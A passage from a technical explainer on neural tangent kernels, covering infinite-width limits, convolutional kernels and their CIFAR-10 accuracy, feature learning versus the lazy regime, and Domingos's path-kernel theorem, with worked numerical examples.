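For example, the network f(x) = a × ReLU(wx) has two parameters. Let a = 2 and w = 1. The slopes of the output with respect to a and w are 1 and 2 at x = 1, and 3 and 6 at x = 3, so Θ(1, 3) = 1 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 15. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with label 3. The network outputs 2, so the error is 1, and a step with η = 0.01 raises a to 2.01 and w to 1.02. The formula predicts that the output at x = 3 will rise by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. It actually rises by 0.1506, from 6 to 6.1506.

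The step also changed the slopes, however, and Θ(1, 3) is now 15.24. For any network of finite width, the tangent kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. The kernel computed on an actual network at a particular moment, whether at initialization, during training or afterward, is called the empirical NTK, or eNTK.

### Training with a constant kernel

Jacot and colleagues proved that both kinds of variation vanish as the hidden layers of a fully connected network widen. If the sums in each layer are scaled as in Neal's formula, the kernel approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. The kernel then stays constant during training, because with so many units, each needs to change only very slightly.

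A constant kernel makes training easy to solve. In the two-point example, the training points had a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 1 to themselves, with labels 1 and −1. If the network starts with an output of zero everywhere, the errors are initially 1 and −1. With infinitely small training steps, the first error shrinks at a rate of 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 times its size, and the second does the same, so after time t the errors are e^(−0.5t) and −e^(−0.5t). The new point has similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the two examples, so its output grows at a rate of (0.8 − 0.4)e^(−0.5t). Over unlimited time, this growth adds up to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, the same score that the kernel regression formula gave.

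If both labels had been 1, the errors would have shrunk at a rate of 1.5, three times as fast. A kernel learns some patterns of labels faster than others, and the eigenvalues of the table of similarities are the rates, here 0.5 and 1.5. Jacot and colleagues give this as a reason to stop training early, since the slowest patterns are typically the noisiest.

A real network's initial function is random rather than zero, and it affects the final predictions away from the training points. Arora and colleagues remove most of this effect by multiplying the output by a small constant. The width their proof requires to guarantee a starting kernel within ε of the limit grows with the fourteenth power of the depth and the inverse fourth power of ε. With ten hidden layers, the depth factor alone is 100 trillion. In practice, the kernel approaches its limit at much smaller widths. When Jacot and colleagues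 trained four-layer networks for 200 steps on inputs from a circle, the kernel grew noticeably at a width of 500 but stayed almost fixed at a width of 10,000.

### Every patch against every patch

The tangent kernel of a deep network comes from a recursion, which applies one rule per layer. For ReLU networks it uses both arc-cosine kernels: order 1 for the units' responses, and order 0 for their slopes, because the slope of the ReLU is a step function. The rule is

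new tangent value = old tangent value × order-0 kernel + order-1 kernel.

The kernel value for the two perpendicular patches starts at their inner product, which is 0. One hidden layer raises it to 0.318, and a second raises it to 0.318 × 0.603 + 0.494 = 0.686. Each patch's value with itself is 3 after the second layer. Training the last layer's weights contributes 0.494 of the 0.686, and training the layers below contributes 0.192.

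The convolutional NTK, or CNTK, of Arora and colleagues applies the same rule to pairs of positions. For two images, it uses a table with an entry for every position in one image paired with every position in the other. Each entry starts as the inner product of the patches around its two positions, and the rule is then applied to it. With 3 by 3 filters, moving up a layer means adding up nine entries, one for each pair of matching positions in the two patches, such as top left with top left. Each entry in a higher layer therefore compares two larger areas, piece by piece.

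The last step reduces the table to a single number, in a way that depends on pooling. Without pooling, it adds up only the entries that pair a position with itself. With global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the whole image, it averages all the entries. For example, if the similarity of two pixels is their product, the three-pixel strips (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a similarity of 0 without pooling. With pooling, the average over all nine pairs is 1/9, the same as for either strip compared with itself, so the shift doesn't change the result.

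Novak and colleagues found that, without pooling, a ConvNet has the same kernel in the Gaussian-process limit as a locally connected network, which has the same layout but separate filters for each position. Sharing filters affects only the entries for pairs of different positions, and the last step discards those. This limit therefore loses the effect of filter sharing, one of the defining properties of a ConvNet. In finite networks trained by gradient descent, sharing can help a great deal even without pooling.

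Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* that a kernel with global pooling, trained on the original images, makes the same predictions as the kernel without pooling trained on every possible shift of every image. In these shifts, pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 such shifts, so training on every shift of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would require 51.2 million examples. The pooled kernel makes the same predictions using only the original 50,000.

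### The gap on CIFAR-10

The kernel still takes a lot of computation. Two 32 by 32 images have over a million pairs of positions, and 50,000 images form 1.25 billion pairs. Arora and colleagues wrote a program fast enough to compute the kernel exactly for all of CIFAR-10, and compared each kernel with a finite ConvNet of the same design. The ConvNets used neither batch normalization (a rescaling of responses that eases training) nor altered copies of the training images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

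| Layers | ConvNet, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | ConvNet, global pooling | Kernel, global pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel reaches 77.43% accuracy, 5.5 points below the corresponding ConvNet. Without pooling, the kernel is more accurate than the ConvNet at 3 layers, but going to 21 layers raises the ConvNet's accuracy by 15.6 points and lowers the kernel's by 0.4. With pooling, depth helps the kernel somewhat and the ConvNet far more.

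Li and colleagues raised the kernel's accuracy by pooling less. Full pooling treats an image as equivalent to a copy shifted by half its width, even if the shift cuts the object in the picture in two. Allowing shifts of only 12 or 16 pixels worked best on CIFAR-10, while 4 was best on a set of centred pictures of clothes. With mirror images added to the training set, the Gaussian-process kernel reached 82.2%. Using 2,048 small patches cut at random from the training images as the first layer's filters raised this to 88.9%. The kernel then depends on the training images, but still not on their labels.

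Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, reached 89.8% without borrowed patches. They built their kernel from counterparts of 3 by 3 convolution, 2 by 2 average pooling and a nonlinearity, and computed it exactly. The best version had ten layers and used a Gaussian function in place of the ReLU formula. The matching ConvNet reached 93.4% with the same mirror images, and adding cropped and partly masked copies to its training raised that to 96.0%.

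Even this kernel depends partly on the data. Shankar and colleagues first whitened the images, using a transformation fitted to the training set to remove correlations between pixels. Without whitening, the accuracy of their five-layer kernel fell from 85.8% to 77.7%, while that of the corresponding ConvNet fell only from 89.8% to 87.8%. The ConvNet can presumably learn most of what whitening provides. The researchers also tuned a setting on the test images, which added about 0.3 percentage points to the kernel's accuracy.

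These kernels correspond to networks in which only the last layer learns, so they are not tangent kernels. Li and colleagues also found that the Gaussian-process kernel did slightly better than the tangent kernel, by 88.9% to 88.4% in their best runs. The tangent kernel is supposed to add the effect of training all the other layers, but this did not improve the results on these images. Training the lower layers of a real ConvNet must do something that the infinite limit leaves out.

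The highest published accuracy for a fixed kernel on CIFAR-10 still seems to be 91.2%, from Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*. They used a tuned kernel from the same family and expanded the training set twentyfold with altered copies, to a million images. A kernel machine compares every pair of training images, so twenty times as many images require 400 times as many comparisons. Even for the original 50,000 images, such a kernel takes around 300 hours of GPU time, while an ordinary Gaussian kernel takes less than a minute. By contrast, the finite ConvNet in Jordan (2024), *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trains to 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds on one GPU.

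The kernel still trails the 96.0% ConvNet by 4.8 points on the standard test images. On CIFAR-10.1, a smaller and harder test set that other researchers collected later, it trails by 10.4 points, 79.4% to 89.8%. The two trained on different altered copies of the images, which may explain some of the difference.

A closer match is possible, and it seems to depend on how the finite network is trained. Adlam and colleagues list earlier results for a globally pooled ConvNet that reached 84.4% with a small learning rate (the η of the gradient step) and no penalty on large weights. The corresponding kernel reached 84.8%. With a large learning rate and a penalty, the ConvNet rose to 86.7%. Small steps keep a network close to the behaviour the kernel describes, and the network seems to do better when training moves it away from that behaviour.

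Shankar and colleagues left open whether the gap is a fundamental limitation of kernel methods or an engineering problem. Later results suggest that the limitation comes from keeping the kernel fixed. In *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024) studied kernel machines that adjust their tables of similarities during training. These had already reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10, and adding noise to the tables raised this to 94.5%, about the level of neural networks with similar architectures. They conclude that a method needn't be a neural network to do well on images, provided it can learn representations from data.

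### Which functions come cheaply

A fixed kernel can still favour some functions over others, and a convolutional kernel does so in a layered way. The eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5 in the two-point example belonged to patterns of labels on two points. The corresponding patterns over all possible inputs are the kernel's eigenfunctions, each with its own eigenvalue. The larger the eigenvalue, the fewer training examples it takes to learn that pattern. The full list of eigenvalues is the kernel's spectrum.

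Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2023), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, worked out the kernel's spectrum for deep ConvNets in the infinite-width limit, assuming non-overlapping patches and no pooling. One of their examples has 12 input pixels in a row. Each first-layer filter covers 3 pixels, each second-layer filter covers two of those patches, and the third layer covers all 12 pixels. The eigenfunctions fall into three groups that match these layers: functions of a single 3-pixel patch, functions of 6 adjacent pixels that do not break down into functions of smaller patches, and functions of all 12 pixels.

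The groups differ greatly in how fast their eigenvalues shrink as the functions oscillate more. For example, with 16 pixels in eight patches of two, a function that depends on one patch and oscillates ten times has an eigenvalue of about 10⁻² under the convolutional tangent kernel, ignoring constants. Its eigenvalue under the kernel of a fully connected network is about 10⁻⁹, because that kernel has the same eigenvalue for a function of one patch as for a function of the whole input that oscillates equally.

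This determines how many examples the kernel needs. Cagnetta and colleagues proved that the error falls at least as fast as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of order 1/d, where d is the effective dimension of the smallest area that contains everything the target function depends on. The kernel achieves this without anyone specifying which patch matters. In the 12-pixel example, d is 2, 4 or 8, because each patch has a fixed length and two numbers describe it. If the exponent were exactly 1/d, halving the error would take 4 times as many examples for a function of one patch, 16 times for two patches and 256 times for the whole strip.

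Cagnetta and colleagues also tested hierarchical functions. They used a second deep ConvNet with random weights to generate the target, so it was built from small patches upwards in the same way as the kernel. The error fell as slowly as it does for functions of the entire input, and they conclude that such functions are "too rich to be efficiently learnable in high dimension". The earlier results may therefore not fully explain why ConvNets are good at images.

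The kernel learns a function efficiently if the function depends on a small area of the input, but not if it depends on a large area through a sequence of simple steps. Inception-v1 recognizes a dog head through such a sequence. The outputs of a random network may well be more complicated than a category like "dog", so the result doesn't rule out that a fixed kernel could learn such categories. But it does show that a kernel can share the layout of a hierarchical function and still not learn it efficiently.

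To justify assuming non-overlapping patches and no pooling, Cagnetta and colleagues trained a version of LeNet with both restrictions on CIFAR-10. It reached 53% accuracy, which they call reasonably close to the standard version's 62%. In separate simulations with overlapping patches, their predictions about error rates still held.

### Convolution, pooling and downsampling separately

Misiakiewicz and Mei, in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, kept the overlapping patches and pooling but used only one convolutional layer. Their images are rings of d pixels, each 1 or −1 at random, and the filters cover q adjacent pixels. These simple inputs allowed them to calculate what each operation contributes.

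Convolution limits which functions the kernel can learn. With q = 3, it can fit x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₆ + x₅, because the pixels in each term lie within one patch, but it can't fit x₁x₁₀, because those two pixels are too far apart to share a patch. A fully connected kernel can generally fit both functions, but the convolutional kernel needs far fewer examples for the functions it can fit.

Pooling adds a preference for functions that change little when the image shifts. In one simulation, d was 30, q was 10, and the target was the sum of the products of every three adjacent pixels, which doesn't change when the ring of pixels is rotated. The predicted numbers of examples, again without constants, are as follows.

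| Kernel | Examples needed for a polynomial of degree ℓ | With d = 30, q = 10, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^ℓ | 27,000 |
| Fully connected, global pooling | d^(ℓ−1) | 900 |
| Convolutional | d q^(ℓ−1) | 3,000 |
| Convolutional, pooling over 5 positions | d q^(ℓ−1) / 5 | 600 |
| Convolutional, global pooling | q^(ℓ−1) | 100 |

As predicted, the convolutional kernel with global pooling needed the fewest examples to learn the target in the simulation, and the fully connected kernel needed the most. Misiakiewicz and Mei then reversed the sign of every second product, so that turning the ring by one position flipped the sign of the target. The kernels with global pooling failed completely on this new target, those with local pooling did worse than before, and those without pooling did equally well on both targets. Pooling builds in the assumption that position doesn't matter much,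 and because the kernel is fixed, training can't change that assumption when the data contradict it.

Downsampling keeps only some of the positions after pooling. As long as its stride is no larger than the pooling window, the functions that pooling favours remain about as easy to learn. A proof supports part of this claim, and numerical checks support the rest. In a single layer, downsampling therefore mainly saves computation, though it might do more in deeper networks.

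Misiakiewicz and Mei study hierarchy with a single layer, pointing out that convolutional kernels gain less from depth than ConvNets do. In earlier work they cite, a one-layer convolutional kernel reached 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A three-layer kernel reached 88.2%, close to the best result from much deeper fixed kernels at the time.

### A hierarchy without data

Both analyses found the nesting even though they used random inputs instead of photographs. It has to appear, because the recursion for the kernel depends only on the two images being compared, the number of layers, the filter sizes, the pooling, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. Infinitely wide ConvNets of the same design therefore have the same kernel whether they are trained on dog breeds, tumours or random labels. The labels affect only the weights on the training examples.

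The eigenfunctions depend on which inputs are common, so they would differ between photographs and random signs. In the simplest case that Cagnetta and colleagues treat, with patches of two pixels, they are plain waves over one or more patches. Relabelling the images would not change the eigenfunctions, whereas training a CKN's filters with labels changes its kernel.

Novak and colleagues trace the concern that Gaussian processes can't learn hierarchical representations back to Neal's work in the 1990s, and remark that hardly anyone had investigated how much it matters in practice. The kernel's nested patches form a hierarchy of size, growing from 3 pixels to 6 to 12. Nothing in the fixed kernel corresponds to the hierarchy of content in Inception-v1, which goes from detecting curves to detecting dog heads.

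## Whether networks in the kernel regime learn features

Although an infinitely wide network's kernel is fixed, gradient descent still adjusts the weights in every layer, so its hidden units might become detectors for curves and dog heads. Whether this is possible depends on how much each unit changes during training.

### Ten thousand small changes

In a network with one hidden layer of N units, scaled as in Neal's formula, each unit's response has a size of about 1 and each output weight has a size of about 1/√N, or 0.01 when N is 10,000.

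Before training, each unit therefore adds or subtracts about 0.01. The signs are random, so the contributions mostly cancel, and the output is about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, rather than the 100 that the units would produce if their contributions all had the same sign.

Suppose the output is wrong by about 1, and gradient descent takes a step with a learning rate of 1.

1. The step changes each unit's incoming weights in proportion to their effect on the output. That effect passes through the output weight, so it is about 0.01, and the unit's response changes by about 0.01.
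2. The output weight multiplies this change by 0.01 again, so each unit shifts the output by about 0.0001.
3. These shifts all have the same sign. If the output needs to rise, units with positive output weights respond more and units with negative ones respond less, and both push it up. Ten thousand shifts of 0.0001 add up to 1.

With a million hidden units, each unit's response would change by only 0.001, but together these changes would still change the output by about 1. Changes in the output weights add a similar amount. In the limit of infinite width, the network learns the task while every hidden unit responds as it did before training.

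Yang and Hu (2020) derive the same rates in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* and apply them to the similarity between two inputs in the hidden layer, which is the product of a unit's responses to the two inputs, averaged over all units. With 10,000 units, this similarity changes by at most about 0.01, and in the infinite-width limit it doesn't change at all.

### Car detectors and transfer

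In 2021, AI safety researchers debated what this implies. Some argued that models in the kernel regime cannot learn features, because a unit that detects cars after training would have to detect them before training, and a random unit is very unlikely to do that. They said such a network also could not learn a car detector on one task and reuse it on another, as engineers hope to do when they train a network on a large collection of images and fine-tune it on a small one.

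The other side doubted that the mathematics supports so strong a conclusion. They objected that the calculation covers a single step, while training takes thousands, but the changes remain of order 1/√N for any number of steps that does not grow with the width. They also argued that large random networks contain subnetworks that perform about as well as trained ones, so a car detector might already be there. It might be, but finding such a subnetwork takes a search guided by the labels, and training with a fixed kernel does not involve one.

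A better objection, which is correct, was that interpretability researchers often study directions instead of single units, and small changes in many units can add up along a direction just as they do in the output. In the example, changes of 0.01 in 10,000 units form a vector of length √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, so the response changes by about 1 along that vector, but by only about 0.01 along a randomly chosen direction.

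However, each unit's change is proportional to its own output weight, so the direction that moves is close to the one the network already uses to compute its output. If the network is learning to tell cars from planes, activity along this direction will come to track cars only in the sense that the output does, and there is no reason to expect a separate direction to develop for wheels.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activity varies most. In a very wide layer, it seems unlikely to pick out what has changed, though the doubters expected it to. The responses of 10,000 units form a vector with a norm of about 100, so activity along the leading directions can vary by tens from one input to the next, and a change of 1 would be hard to see.

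Transfer learning has the same problem. In the simplest form, engineers keep the hidden layers fixed and replace the output weights with new ones fitted to the new task. The result depends only on the similarities that the hidden layers compute. Training leaves these similarities unchanged, so Yang and Hu conclude that the first round of training has no effect on the second. They prove that this remains true in the limit even if engineers fine-tune the whole network.

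The critics of the kernel picture conceded that a weak kind of transfer remains if the network keeps its old output weights. Suppose that after the old task the network outputs 1 on each of two photographs of cars. The photographs have a similarity of 0.8, and the new task includes a label for only the first. Fine-tuning corrects the error on the first photograph and changes the output on the second by 0.8 times as much.

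If the new label is 1, no correction is needed, and the second photograph keeps its score of 1. A network starting from an output of zero would have scored it only 0.8. If the new task labels cars −1, the correction is −2 and the second photograph scores 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is worse than the −0.8 it would have scored from a zero start. A real car detector would help equally in both cases, since only the sign of its output weight would have to change. In the kernel regime, the network carries over only its old outputs, which help if the new task uses the same labels and can hurt otherwise.

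The doubters' broader argument was that fixed kernels seemed to match networks closely on the original task, so if kernels learned no features, features would have nothing to do with good performance. The remaining gap between kernels and networks on CIFAR-10 weakens this argument, and most tests have used simple tasks because kernels take so much computation on large ones. But the doubters were right to ask for experiments on the internals of such models, since people can misread a correct proof.

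### A limit in which features move

Features can still change during training at infinite width if the network is scaled differently. Yang and Hu analyse a scaling in which the output weights are about 1/N and the learning rate is N times larger. With 10,000 units, the output weights are about 0.0001. These smaller weights reduce a step's effect on each unit, but the larger learning rate multiplies that effect by 10,000, so each unit's response changes by about 1. The output adds up these 10,000 changes, each multiplied by 0.0001, so it again changes by about 1.

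Before training, the random signs now leave an output of only 0.01, which shrinks to zero as the network widens. Yang and Hu extend this scaling to deeper networks and call it maximal update parametrization, or μP. It lets the weights in every layer change as much as possible while keeping the responses from growing without limit.

They also prove a theorem about all scalings in which the starting weights and learning rates vary as powers of the width. In some of these, training diverges or the output never changes. In every other case, as the width goes to infinity, either the features change during training or the network trains with a fixed kernel, but not both.

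The proof covers fully connected networks with particular smooth nonlinearities. It depends on the nonlinearity because in a linear network where only the first layer trains, the features change while the kernel stays fixed. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight, and describes both kinds of limit for any architecture.

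PyTorch's default scaling falls in the kernel regime, because the learning rate has to be inversely proportional to the width to keep training stable. Finite networks with this scaling still learn features. The theorem implies only that feature learning would fade if the networks kept getting wider under the same scaling.

Two experiments by Yang and Hu partly meet the request for evidence. The first used Word2Vec, an early method that places similar words close together in a space. After training, the positions of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, while in the feature-learning limit the cities separated from the states. The feature-learning limit also did better than the kernel on word analogies and on Omniglot, a test of recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples, and finite networks approached its performance as they widened. The Omniglot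 comparison matters because the network keeps its output weights there, so the kernel could have transferred something. However, Yang and Hu had to use very shallow networks because the feature-learning limit is hard to compute.

"Feature learning" also has a weaker meaning in the theorem than in work on circuits. In the theorem, it means only that the responses in the last hidden layer change during training by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the network gets wider, and a unit's responses can change a great deal without the unit coming to track anything a person could name.

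Learning the hidden weights can lower a network's expected error even when the labels are pure noise. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, calculated this for a network with one hidden layer, where the right answer was always zero. With 10,000 hidden units, 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the expected error after n examples is about 500,000/n if the hidden weights are fixed and at most about 13,737/n if they are trained. The trained network fits less of the noise despite having twice as many adjustable weights. The result assumes many more examples than hidden units and averages over plausible weights instead of running gradient descent, so its setting differs considerably from ordinary practice.

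Theorists now treat the fixed kernel as one limit among several. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a physics-like theory of training is emerging. They list kernel regression among the solvable settings, which they compare with the harmonic oscillator in physics. Among the useful limits, they include the contrast between "lazy" learning (the kernel regime) and "rich" learning (feature learning). Arthur Jacot, who introduced the tangent kernel, is a co-author. The theory they describe mainly predicts coarse averages, and they expect it to complement interpretability research much as physics complements biology.

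Theory for the rich regime is less developed. In *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers still use methods whose justification comes from the kernel regime, such as penalising how far the weights move from their starting values. In the kernel regime, training with a vanishingly small penalty gives the same solution as gradient descent without it. Once features change during training, even a vanishingly small penalty can lead to a different solution, which fits the training data equally well but may give different answers on new inputs.

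### The tangent kernel of a ResNet

This leaves open whether an ordinary image network is in the kernel regime. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured this for ResNet20, a 20-layer ConvNet with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100.

They computed the network's table of similarities at different times and treated each table as one long list of numbers. The distance between two tables is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. If the similarity between the two training points in the earlier example fell from 0.5 to 0, the distance would be 0.11. Doubling every entry would give a distance of 0, because the distance depends only on the entries' relative sizes.

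The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then drifted slowly and steadily. Engineers usually lower the learning rate late in training, which could have caused the slowdown by itself, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate and saw the same pattern.

The kernel's early change reduced error. Fort and colleagues trained the network normally for a while, then froze its tangent kernel and finished training with the frozen kernel. Freezing the kernel at epoch 3 or 4 gave at most a third of the error that came from freezing it before training. Freezing it somewhere between epoch 30 and epoch 90 worked essentially as well as training the network normally for all 200 epochs.

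For much of its training, then, a ResNet is close to a kernel machine whose kernel it has learned. Finding out where its features came from requires looking at the early epochs, which the fixed-kernel theory describes worst. Even at extremely low learning rates, Fort and colleagues found that the ordinary network beat a kernel frozen within the first few epochs.

The network also settles on a region of solutions early. The researchers copied a partly trained network and trained the two copies on differently shuffled data. Copies made after two or three epochs ended up in the same region, in the sense that averaging their weights gave a network that still worked. Copies made earlier ended up in separate regions.

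### Alignment with the labels

A kernel that changes during training may be moving towards the one that makes the task trivial, which assigns a similarity of 1 to two images of the same class and 0 to any other pair. Canatar and Pehlevan, in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how close the kernels of trained ResNets come to this. They trained 48 versions on CIFAR-10 with different settings and analysed the 36 that fitted more than 95% of the training images. As each layer's kernel, they used the inner product of the layer's responses to two images, which is simpler to compute than the tangent kernel.

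Alignment with the labels rose from layer to layer, while alignment with the raw pixels fell. In the most accurate network, the last hidden layer started with 256 independent directions and ended with about ten that mattered, one for each class. But high alignment in the last layers did not guarantee high accuracy on new images. One network reached almost perfect alignment there on the training images but classified only 75.2% of new ones correctly. Average alignment across all layers was a better predictor of test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92.

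The tangent kernel also aligned with the labels during training, but Canatar and Pehlevan tested this only on a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits.

Strong alignment can be a disadvantage for interpretability. A perfectly aligned kernel indicates that two photographs both show dogs but carries no information about snouts or fur. The features a network combines to reach its answer are more likely to appear in the middle layers, where alignment is still incomplete.

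### Reshaping and rescaling

Real networks have limited width, which seems to affect ConvNets differently from fully connected networks. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Baglioni, Keup and colleagues studied networks whose width is comparable to the number of training examples. They averaged over plausible weights, as in Watanabe's calculation.

In a fully connected network with one hidden layer and one output, the data change the kernel mainly by multiplying all of it by a single number. This has little effect on what the network can express. In the two-point example, doubling every similarity would halve the weights on the training points, and the new point's score would still be 0.8. (With a penalty λ, the doubling would act like a smaller penalty.)

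In a convolutional kernel, the data can change the weight of different patch comparisons separately. For instance, the kernel could give more weight to similarity around wheels and less to similarity in the sky, which would change which photographs count as similar. Baglioni and colleagues find that this reweighting happens layer by layer in deep ConvNets. The infinite-width limit removes it, which may help explain why ConvNets outperform their own fixed kernels on photographs.

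The theory is an approximation, but it agreed well with simulations of networks with up to about ten layers and about a thousand training examples, apart from two kinds of systematic error. It also gives some reason for caution about feature learning, because in the theory most of the improvement under μP came from predictions varying less from one network to another, not from a large change in the average prediction.

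### Kernel eigenvectors as images

A fixed kernel can still contain features a person would recognize. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) split such a kernel's predictions into parts and displayed each part as an image.

The split uses the eigenvectors of the table of similarities. In the two-point example, one eigenvector is the pattern where the points agree and the other is the pattern where they differ. With labels of 1 and 0, the new point's score is 0.8, and each pattern contributes 0.4. With labels of 1 and −1, the score is still 0.8, but all of it comes from the pattern where they differ. Tsilivis and Kempe call each part of the prediction a feature. The labels determine how much a feature counts and in which direction, and the kernel and the training images determine everything else.

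They drew each feature by calculating how much each pixel of a given photograph affects it. They trained kernels of seven architectures to separate cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and for a photograph of a car, the first five features looked much the same across all seven. The fourth seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. A model can therefore have recognizable features without learning them, much as convolutional kernel networks find edge filters without labels. The pictures do not show where in a network a feature is, since each feature draws on every parameter.

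The work was mainly about adversarial examples, which are images altered almost imperceptibly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Tsilivis and Kempe call a feature useful if it predicts the label better than guessing, and robust if it still does so after such alterations. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) later proved a version of this. Many features with smaller eigenvalues were useful but not robust, and looked like noise to people.

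Interpreting a kernel machine feature by feature is difficult because some of the features that make its predictions accurate mean nothing to a human viewer, even though each has an exact mathematical definition. Discarding the fragile features did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

Tsilivis and Kempe used the kernel to predict how networks would fail. They calculated changes to the input from the kernel, without access to any trained network's weights, and tested them on wide two-layer networks trained with small steps. These changes reduced the networks' accuracy about as much as changes computed from the networks, and eventually brought it to zero. This is a success on the test of prediction, but only for networks that stay close to the kernel regime, and it concerns changes to the input, not to a feature inside the network.

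Tsilivis and Kempe then followed the tangent kernel of an ordinary deep ConvNet under adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. The kernel moved further than in standard training but settled much earlier, and more of its weight went to the 20 largest eigenvalues. Since the robust features of a fixed kernel are among those with the largest eigenvalues, this suggests that the network was learning new robust features and relying on them more. Visualizing features takes a lot of computation, so Tsilivis and Kempe did it only for fairly simple fixed kernels and did not show what the new features looked like.

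How easily a kernel machine is fooled depends on its kernel. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested Gaussian kernels and the related Laplacian kernels, which do not come from any network. On three sets of small greyscale images, the kernel machines generally lost accuracy more slowly than standard networks as the alterations to the images grew.

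Robustness depended as much on the training method as on the kernel. One test used KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 40 out of 255. A Gaussian kernel machine trained with a logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet. The same kind of kernel trained with squared error kept only 12.5%. The logistic version's robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

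On CIFAR-10 the advantage over LeNet disappeared. The two were about equally robust when the researchers limited the total size of the alteration, and LeNet was more robust when they limited the change to each pixel.

Yadav and colleagues also tested recursive feature machines, kernel machines that learn features by repeatedly reweighting their inputs. More rounds of reweighting could make these machines easier to fool. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, reweighting raised a Gaussian kernel's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and the resulting machine was the most robust model in the comparison.

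## Any trained network written as a sum over its training examples

The tangent kernel of an ordinary ConvNet changes a great deal early in training, so no kernel computed at a single moment describes the whole run. Domingos's path kernel instead sums the tangent kernel over all of training. The resulting formula applies whether or not the network learns features.

### The theorem and its proof

In one small step of gradient descent on the squared error, each training example moves the output at x in proportion to its error and its tangent-kernel similarity to x. For other losses, −Lᵢ′ takes the place of the error, where Lᵢ′ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with the network's output on it. With infinitely small steps, the output at x therefore changes at the rate

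df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′ Θₜ(x, xᵢ),

where Θₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. Adding up these changes over the whole run gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the network before training. So far this is bookkeeping: the final output is the initial output plus every push that each example gave it. To turn the formula into something like a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, then multiplies and divides each term by it:

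f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with aᵢ = −∫ Lᵢ′ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / K(x, xᵢ).

For squared error, the weight aᵢ is the average gap between label and output on example i during training. The moments when the example was most similar to x count most in this average.

The model f(x) = w²x has one parameter, so we can work through it by hand. Suppose w starts at 1 and the only training example is x = 1 with label 4. The slope of the output with respect to w is 2wx, so the tangent kernel between x and the example is 4w²x. Gradient descent raises w² at the rate 4w²(4 − w²). The path kernel is therefore x times the integral of 1/(4 − u), where u = w².

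If training stops when w² reaches 3, the integral runs from 1 to 3 and the path kernel is x ln 3, or about 1.10x. The weight is 2/ln 3, or about 1.82, which lies between the initial error of 3 and the final error of 1. Their product is 2x. Adding the initial model, which is x, gives 3x, the model's actual output. (If training continues until w² = 4, the path kernel grows without limit and the weight shrinks to zero, but their product settles at 3x.)

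### Weights that change with the query

In this small model, x cancels out of the formula for the weight, so the weight is 1.82 for every query. In larger networks, the weight generally depends on the query. Suppose training lasts two units of time, and an example's error averages 1 in the first unit and 0.2 in the second. If a query's similarity to the example is 1 during the first unit and 0 during the second, the example's weight is 1. If the similarities are reversed, the weight is 0.2.

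A third query might have a similarity of 1 in the first half and −1 in the second. The example moves the output by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, but the path kernel is zero, so no weight can reproduce the change. None of this can happen in an ordinary kernel machine, because the representer theorem gives each example one weight for all queries.

Domingos also offers a version that puts the errors inside the kernel and sets every weight to −1. But this function includes the error on only one of its two inputs, so it isn't symmetric and therefore isn't a kernel. The term f₀(x) also depends on the query, and a penalty on large parameters adds another term that doesn't correspond to any training example.

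The theorem holds for any differentiable model trained in this way, including w²x. A ConvNet's design enters only through its gradients. The theorem applies equally to a ConvNet that recognizes dogs by their heads and to one that has memorized random labels.

### A superposition of the training examples

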